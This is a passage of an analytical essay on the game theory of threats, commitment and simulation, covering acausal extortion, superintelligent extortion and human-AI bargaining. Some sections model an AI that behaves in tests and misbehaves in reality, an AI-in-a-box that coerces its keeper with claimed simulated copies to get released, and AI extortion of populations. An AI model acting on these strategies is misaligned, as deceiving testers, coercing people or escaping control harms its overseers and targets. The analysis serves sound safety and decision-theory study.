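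Looking can also harm both players. In one example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them then protects their share with a four-letter password. The other could steal it and end up with 200, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so nobody tries. If the would-be thief can easily simulate the choice of password, theft becomes safe. The partner foresees this and never joins the business, so neither earns the 100.

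### Leaders whose moves are costly to see

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) shows that if the follower must pay to see the leader's move, the leader's advantage disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the payment. A follower who is certain what the leader has done won't pay to check, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep to a costly commitment. Bagwell's noisy observation has the same effect.

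The running example is consistent with this. In its only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the target never looks and the threat fails. The threatener keeps its 49 in an equilibrium where both sides randomise, so Vardy's result doesn't rule out a successful threat.

*The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard models of competing firms, if observing the leader's move costs a small amount, both sides get the same equilibrium payoffs as if the move were hidden. It also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes err. A follower who expects occasional errors can learn something by looking. In the running example, a target that expected the threatener to commit itself by mistake 2% of the time would pay 1 to look.

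### When the assumptions fail

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that their results are limited by three assumptions: the simulation is perfectly accurate, the simulated agent can't react to being simulated, and the simulating agent always makes its best reply to what it sees. The first matters because errors in the target's model weaken a threat in the ways already described, and the other two matter just as much.

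A threatener that could tell when someone was simulating it would act committed in the simulation and bluff in reality, so the target would learn nothing by looking. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example of what an agent loses if it can't tell the difference. An AI gets 1 by investing a user's money and 3 by stealing it, but the user first runs it once in simulation. If it steals there, the user dismisses it and it gets 0. If it could recognise the simulation, it would invest there, steal in reality and get 3. If it can't, its best strategy is to steal with 25% probability each time, which gets it 1.125 on average.

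Repeated tests restrict such an agent further. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies an agent that gets 10 if it misbehaves in reality and 1 if it behaves, but 0 if it misbehaves in any test. The agent faces a fixed number of tests and can't tell them from reality. With one test, it does best to misbehave 44% of the time, and with five tests, 7%. With nine or more, it does best never to misbehave. The paper calls this a disciplining effect, as distinct from screening, which means detecting and rejecting bad agents.

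Here the tester gains by looking because it has fixed its response in advance, and that response punishes the behaviour it wants to prevent. A target would also gain by looking if it could withhold something the threatener wanted whenever it saw a commitment. But the target in the running example can only comply or refuse. If it always makes its best reply, it rewards the commitment it sees. If it would refuse whatever it saw, looking only lowers its payoff by c.

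In the 2023 paper, looking also reveals how any random choice will turn out. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) lets the looker learn only the probabilities. In its example, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot. Each gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses $100,000 if it steals. Bob can replace a fully honest robot with one that cooperates only five times in six, because Alice still breaks even on average by lending to it. But she then gains nothing by paying to look, so the arrangement breaks down and she refuses to lend.

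The same reasoning undermines a threat. Suppose the threatener loses slightly less by committing to follow through less often. Its best commitment is then to follow through after 10% of refusals, the lowest rate at which a target who sees the commitment might comply. At that rate, the target loses 10 on average by refusing, the same as by complying. Looking therefore gives it no advantage over always refusing, and it won't look if doing so involves any loss, however small. The threatener then has no reason to commit, so the threat fails.

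This depends on the target having only two options. If Alice can also lend on terms that limit both her profit and her possible loss, looking can again benefit both sides. A target that could comply in part might likewise have a reason to look. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that looking never helps both players if the simulated player sees the looker's move before acting. A threatener does see a refusal before acting, but the theorem excludes responses that are worse for both sides than some alternative, such as carrying out the threat.

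Both players may also be able to look. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers players who watch simulations of their own interaction without being sure that they aren't in one themselves. It shows that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so joint simulation could in theory leave everyone worse off. The paper predicts that in practice players would agree to it only if each expected to gain. A target that would get 0 without joint simulation has no reason to agree to a simulation that would expose it to a threat.

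### A threatener that punishes ignorance

A threatener might try to get around this defence by harming anyone who avoids looking. Schelling's policeman could similarly ticket every driver who disobeyed a signal, including those who hadn't seen it. This would work because drivers can learn the rule long before they reach the junction.

For an acausal threat to work, the target would have to predict the penalty for not looking. But a target that hasn't modelled the threatener can't tell whether the penalty is real or a bluff. Harming people who haven't looked therefore doesn't make others more likely to look, unless they can learn about the penalty without learning anything else about the threatener.

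Suppose that 20% of targets look and comply, while 80% refuse without looking. A threatener that harms only those who look and refuse gets 0.2 × 50 = 10 per target on average. If it also harms those who refuse without looking, it gets 6. To make up the difference, this added penalty would have to lead at least 7.3% of all targets to look and comply instead of refusing blindly. But it can influence those targets only if they can detect it, and they have avoided acquiring that ability.

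Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the related point that a threat has no influence on people who expect punishment whatever they do. Its influence depends on how much their choice changes the chance of harm. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because nobody can prove how they voted, so a threatener can't make the punishment depend on the vote. Likewise, a threatener that can't tell who has looked can't single out those who haven't, but it can't spare them either. In the example above, it would still harm everyone who refused, because doing so would get it 6 per target.

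Ignorance therefore protects an individual only if the threatener can see it and has no good reason to punish it. The defence also fails against a threatener that would harm refusers anyway, perhaps out of a taste for revenge. If a share s of threateners are like that, a target that refuses without looking loses 100s on average. A target known to look would lose 10, because the other threateners would then commit themselves too. Not looking is better only if s is below 10%, the usual threshold. Above that, the target should comply, which it can do without looking.

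### A target that has already looked

Schelling noted that being out of town when a threat arrives does no good if the sender has already committed to it. Being unreachable helps only before the sender commits. Similarly, in the Commitment Game, a player who has looked and seen R does best to choose U. If it then ignored what it had seen, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

Once a target has seen a real commitment, it can resist only by refusing a threat that has already been made, which is difficult. Not looking is in effect an easier way to refuse. If looking takes no resources, a target that refuses without looking gets the same payoffs as one that looks and refuses anyway, but it never has to turn down a demand while knowing that harm will follow. Ignorance is therefore useful to agents that always make their best reply, because they couldn't keep to a refusal once they had looked, but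 agents that can reliably keep to a refusal don't need it.

In these games, looking means learning what the other player will actually do. A general argument can't reveal that, so someone who has only read or thought about the argument for acausal threats hasn't looked, and has given a threatener no more reason to be committed than it had before.

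## Threats from a superintelligence that is already present

The target of an acausal threat has to predict an agent that may never exist and guess what it wants. A superintelligence that already exists can state its demand, offer evidence that it is serious, and harm someone who refuses while other targets watch. It can also expect to meet those targets again. The main remaining question is whether it would carry out its threat, and it has reasons to do so that a future superintelligence lacks.

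### A reason to follow through

Suppose a superintelligence makes the demand of the running example to one target after another, and each target knows how it treated the earlier ones. Targets comply as long as it has harmed everyone who refused, and they stop complying for good once it has let someone off. After a refusal, the superintelligence can save 5 by doing nothing, or lose 5 and go on collecting 50 from each later target. If δ is the chance each time that there will be another encounter, following through is worthwhile when

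50δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which is true whenever δ is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

A superintelligence that follows causal decision theory meets this condition as easily as any other, because harming one target causes later targets to comply. The dispute over decision theory therefore matters much less here than it does for acausal threats. But the causal argument holds only if later targets respond to the superintelligence's record of carrying out threats. There is also an equilibrium in which every target refuses regardless of that record, so following through gains the superintelligence nothing.

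The superintelligence could also carry out part of the threat as a demonstration, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists as a way to show commitment. Suppose it can inflict a tenth of the harm and lose only 0.5, a tenth of the usual loss. Since compliance is worth 50, a bluffer would do the same if it expected the demonstration to raise the chance of compliance by more than one percentage point. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the superintelligence would carry out the rest of the threat. The essay notes more generally that both sides want to look firm whatever their real policies are, so each should judge a signal by its strength.

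Repeated encounters also give the target more reason to refuse, because giving in invites further demands. If a target expects one surrender to lead to nine more demands that it will also meet, it expects to lose 100 in total by complying, as much as it would lose from the harm. A target can make surrender worse for itself by announcing that it never gives in, because giving in would then damage its credibility. The essay's example is the United States' public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands.

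### Showing the commitment

A superintelligence could show its targets the code that determines what it does if they refuse its demands. They would have to check that the code does what it seems to do, that the superintelligence is running it, and that nothing else could override it. People can't check this for a large neural network, let alone for a superintelligence.

But they might not need to understand the superintelligence. It could hand the decision to a simple device that it can't recall, like the program in Mechanical Blackmail. Engineers can read a short program even if they can't understand the mind that wrote it. They would still have to check that the device was genuine, and a superintelligence might be very good at making fakes. In the threat model, the threat can work even if inspectors miss most fakes, but not if they miss nearly all of them.

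If a superintelligence were so good at making fakes that inspectors doubted its device, it could let them choose the tests or have people they trusted build the device. These options make the bluffing argument much weaker when the superintelligence is already present.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that an AI which predicts humans perfectly but remains opaque to them would be at a disadvantage, because it could verify their commitments but they could not verify its commitments. A device that humans could read would remove that disadvantage, and each side would then want to commit first.

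### Retaliation

A target that is present can also retaliate. In an example from the same essay, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him. Bob is then given a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers.

| | Bob has no button | Bob has a button |
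|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss if she carries out the threat | $500 | $2,500 |
| Bob's loss if she carries it out | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Chance of payment Alice needs for the threat to be worthwhile | 33% | 71% |
| Chance of follow-through above which Bob should pay | 10% | 9% |

Bob's button makes the threat much less attractive to Alice, but once she has committed to it, refusing is no safer for him, because carrying out the threat would now harm him slightly more.

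The essay suggests that keeping every powerful agent vulnerable, or averse to risk, could be a promising way to prevent extortion. This might be hard for humans to do with a superintelligence. If it kept copies of itself in many places, they might have little to retaliate against, and it might foresee and block whatever they tried. Their threat to retaliate would also have to be credible, although according to the essay, people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

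### Many targets

A superintelligence might threaten a whole population at once. Suppose it tells ten people that it will harm all of them unless all ten comply. Each person can then prevent the harm only if the other nine comply. Suppose also that the harm to each person is 100, and that complying is as bad for them as a harm of 10. If each of the other nine independently has a 90% chance of complying, all nine comply 39% of the time, so complying reduces a person's expected harm by 39 and is worthwhile. If the chance is 75%, all nine comply less than 8% of the time, so complying reduces expected harm by less than 8, and each person does better to refuse.

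The superintelligence could avoid this problem by threatening people separately, as long as it could harm each one without harming the rest. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that separate threats would work well against people who don't help one another. If they coordinate, however, the threatener gains less from each of them and still risks retaliation from all of them.

Several superintelligences might also threaten the same target. The essay calls this a "threat auction" and tentatively suggests that it would not work well. If ten of them each make the demand from the running example, the target loses 100 by obeying them all. If the target can lose no more than 100 however many of them carry out their threats, it gains nothing by obeying them all.

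### The AI that claims to hold copies of its keeper

In *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), Stuart Armstrong imagined a threat from an AI confined to a computer, where it can only compute and talk to its keepers. In the version retold on the blog Slate Star Codex, the AI tells a keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will harm them unless he lets it out. When he answers that he doesn't care about copies, the AI says that it created them five minutes ago and that they are all hearing this same message. There are a million copies and only one original, so he is almost certainly a copy. Each copy therefore has reason to open what it believes is the box. The original has the same reason, and when he opens the box, the AI gets out.

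The keeper can doubt whether the copies exist and, if they do, whether he is one of them. The AI's argument addresses only the second doubt. Slate Star Codex includes the necessary condition, "if it's telling the truth", but the large number of copies makes it easy to overlook. If the keeper thinks there is a 1% chance that the copies exist, and hearing the message doesn't change that estimate, his chance of being a copy can't be more than 1%, however many the AI claims to have made.

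Some theories of self-locating belief give a different answer. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should weight each possibility in proportion to the number of observers in his situation that it contains. A world with a million copies would then get about a million times as much weight as one without them.

| Chance that the copies exist, before counting observers | Number of copies | Chance of being a copy, ordinary reasoning | Chance of being a copy, self-indication assumption |
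|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

Suppose the harm to a copy is 100, and the harm to the original from letting the AI out is 10. If the keeper has a 1% chance of being a copy, the expected harm is 1 from refusing and 9.9 from opening the box, so he should refuse. At 99.99%, he should open the box unless he thinks that releasing the AI would do a million or more in harm. On the self-indication assumption, the AI could make almost any keeper nearly certain of being a copy just by claiming a larger number of copies, unless he found larger claims correspondingly less believable. Many people would count that against the assumption.

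There are good reasons to doubt that the copies exist. An AI that has only exchanged text with its keeper would have little information to reconstruct his mind from. It would gain as much by claiming to run the copies as by running them, as long as the original keeper can't see inside the computer. It also can't build a reputation by harming them, because he never finds out whether it did. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, which describes a version with a trillion simulated people, notes that it is hard to judge whether an AI is lying without knowing its motives. Keepers who could inspect the computer might be able to verify the copies, but they could probably also switch it off.

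Several Slate Star Codex readers replied that a copy of them would be someone else, and that nothing done to it would hurt them. This reply works against the AI's opening threat but not against its claim that the listener may be a copy, because a copy would give the same reply and be wrong about its own safety. Another reader thought caring about one's copies was as justified as caring about one's future self, because both share one's memories.

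The blog also considers the stranger possibility that two identical minds are a single consciousness spread across both. On that view, the AI could capture most of a person by making copies and then changing them slightly. One objector pointed out that creating a perfect replica on the Moon would then immediately make the person on Earth half as conscious.

Even a keeper who believes that the copies exist can adopt a policy of refusing. Vice also suggests rigorously ignoring certain kinds of blackmail. If the copies are accurate enough to make the keeper unsure whether he is one of them, the AI can find out how he will respond by letting them answer before it speaks to him. If they give in, he will let it out. If they refuse, he will refuse too, and the AI gains nothing by making the threat.

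### Bargaining between humans and AI

The keeper in Armstrong's story starts with nearly all the power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with human goals. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides can divide a pot of resources or fight over it. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so there is usually a division both sides would prefer to war.

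Suppose the pot is worth 100, the AIs would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 from fighting, whoever won. The AIs then expect 50 from war and the humans expect 30, so any deal that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. In this model, threatening war works as a way to get a larger share.

The first cause of war Goldstein gives is disagreement about who would win. Suppose the AIs put their chance of victory at 80% and the humans put it at 50%. The AIs then want at least 70, but the humans will give up no more than 60. He thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

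Another cause is a shift in power that makes promises unreliable. In a simple example, humans and AIs divide a pot of 100 this year and another next year, and the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 30% to 70% in between. If the humans fight now, they have a 70% chance of winning both pots, which is worth 140, minus the 10 they would lose by fighting, or 130. If they wait, they could expect only 20 from fighting next year, so the AIs could leave them with as little as that. Even if the AIs gave them the whole pot this year, the humans would get only 120 in total. They therefore attack, even though the AIs would promise them a better deal next year if the promise could be enforced. Goldstein thinks AI capabilities could grow quickly and unevenly enough to create this problem.

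Growing power affects a threat in a similar way, since a threat also includes a promise not to harm a target that complies. Suppose a target expects a 30% chance of harm if it refuses and a 25% chance if it complies, because the AI may soon be strong enough to break its word. Complying then reduces the expected harm by only 5 but means giving up 10, so the target does better to refuse. To threaten people successfully, an AI has to convince them both that it will harm them if they refuse and that it won't if they comply.

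Goldstein adds that the two sides might fail to limit a war once it began. Human armies can settle on limits such as sparing cities or civilians, partly because both sides have them. AIs may have neither, which leaves fewer focal points to agree on. His proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, building AI systems that analyse information as humans do, and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions or even a territory of their own.

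Making AIs easier to interpret would prevent some wars by helping humans judge what an AI could do and whether it would keep a promise. But it would also help them see when an AI was committed to harming anyone who refused its demands. They might then avoid a war by giving in to a demand they would have rejected from an AI they couldn't interpret.

Goldstein limits his analysis to systems near human-level power. He thinks strategic models are uninteresting when one side is dramatically stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. A superintelligence with that much power could often take what it wanted, and would need threats only for things it couldn't take, such as people's willing work or a decision that only they could make. His account therefore applies best to a period when AI systems are powerful but still have something to fear from humans.

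### When AI systems read each other's code

Two AI systems might be able to show each other their source code, which would remove much of the uncertainty humans face. In a program game between them, the two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

According to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Cooper and colleagues state it, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

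A successful threat in the running example easily meets that condition. The next table shows the example as a game in which both programs choose at the same time, with the target's payoff listed first.

| | Threatener harms | Threatener does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −110, 45 | −10, 50 |
| Target refuses | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

The threatener can always hold the target to a payoff of −100 by harming it, and the target can hold the threatener to 0 by refusing. If the target complies and suffers no harm, the target gets −10 and the threatener gets 50. If the target refuses and suffers no harm, both get 0. Both outcomes are possible in equilibrium because each party gets at least the payoff that the other can hold it to.

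Two short programs are enough to sustain compliance. The threatener's program harms the target unless the target has submitted one particular compliant program. The target's program complies if the threatener has submitted exactly that threatening program, and refuses otherwise. Switching to another program would get the target −100 at best and the threatener 0 at best, so neither gains by it, and the threatener never has to lose 5.

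The theorem allows even worse outcomes for the target. The target could comply and still suffer harm 80% of the time, for an average of −90, yet have no better program to submit. This is possible because the theorem guarantees each player only as much as it would get if the others did their worst to it. If the minimum were instead what each player would get without a threat, the target's minimum would be 0 and no equilibrium could contain a successful threat.

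Cooper and colleagues illustrate cooperation with an example that has the same feature. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to every player, including themselves, and keeping 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 keep their 8, and player 1 leaves them alone | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Players 2 and 3 both give | 6 | 6 | 6 |
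| Both keep their 8, and player 1 punishes player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Programs can sustain the outcome in which players 2 and 3 both give, because if either stopped, player 1 would punish it, the other would stop giving too, and it would end up with at most 5. Cooper and colleagues treat this outcome as cooperation, and it gives the three players the largest total, 18 compared with 16. But players 2 and 3 would each have 8 if player 1 left them alone, so by the definition in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, player 1 is extorting 2 from each of them. The same kind of program can enforce a useful agreement or a demand, and the folk theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

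These programs compare text, so the threatener's program might fail to recognise a slightly different version of the compliant program and harm a target that was ready to comply. Simulation and proof can avoid this mistake, but they don't determine which side gives way. For agents that can simulate each other perfectly, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds a firm refusal and a successful threat equally plausible at first sight, and says it isn't clear which side gains when both become better at prediction.

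The essay suggests one reason AI systems might still hold back from making threats. An AI that decides to threaten others may expect similar AIs to reach the same decision and threaten it. An updateless AI might choose as if it didn't yet know whether it would be the threatener or the target, and so might never threaten anyone.

In the running example, that reasoning doesn't rule out threats. When the target complies, the threatener gains 50 and the target loses 10, so an AI with an equal chance of being on either side would average 20. It would average −52.5 when the target refused and the threatener followed through. If the two sides' payoffs are comparable, the AI would favour threats unless more than about 28% of targets refused. If the threatener gained only the 10 that the target lost, the AI would average 0 from compliance and could only lose from threats. The argument against extortion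 is therefore strongest when a demand only moves resources from one agent to another.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to build agents that read each other's programs. Agents trained in the usual way store their policies as millions of numbers in a neural network, which other agents can't usefully read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had agents express their policies as source code, using large language models to write and interpret it.

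Their method improves one agent's code at a time. It holds the other agents' code fixed and gives that code to a language model, which writes a program intended to be the best reply. The agents then play the game, and the model revises the program using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs properly. The method then moves on to another agent.

Lin and colleagues report that the method effectively solves several standard coordination games, in which players do well by matching their choices, and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Neither kind of task involves one agent threatening to harm another to get something from it. The results are evidence that language models can read and adapt to another agent's program, which a threat between such agents would require. They don't show how often the models would make threats or give in to them.

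Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already presented a similar idea at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They evaluated language models in games where each model could see the others' code, relying mainly on prompts rather than repeated revision. Lin and colleagues credit them as the first to propose language models as approximate interpreters in such games.

If the best-reply method were applied to the running example, the starting programs and the order of revision would determine whether the target complied, much as the order of commitment does in a commitment race. A test of threats could look for this effect.

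However, a successful threat might not last through further revisions. Suppose the target's new code complies regardless of what the threatener's code contains. The threatener then gets 50 with or without the instruction to harm refusers, so it gains nothing by keeping that instruction. If a later revision dropped it, the target's best reply would be to refuse again. The instruction would be more likely to last if the target complied only after finding it in the threatener's code, because the threatener would then lose 50 by removing it.

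### Reassurance that expires

One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* feared that its reassurance would no longer hold once AI exists, even AI aligned with human values. The commenter was very probably Wei Dai, because the comment describes its writer's own aim in nearly the same words as a passage Dai (2018) had already published in *Beyond astronomical waste*.

Dai's worry follows from the conditions for a successful threat. AI systems might model one another accurately enough to tell commitment from bluff, and an AI acting for humans could bring them into an exchange that they couldn't have entered alone. Suppose an AI faithfully served its owners and always chose the best response to its situation. Another AI could commit to harming those owners unless the faithful AI complied, and the faithful AI would recognize the commitment and give in. Because its concern for its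 owners would lead it to comply, good intentions alone wouldn't protect them. It would also need a policy for handling threats.

The comment doesn't offer such a policy. Dai says in it that a full understanding probably requires solving philosophical problems that people won't solve soon, except perhaps with a superintelligence's help. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai considers mistakes likely in a related set of problems because they are philosophical and no experiment seems able to show where the reasoning has gone wrong. In the comment, Dai therefore asks for AIs whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them.
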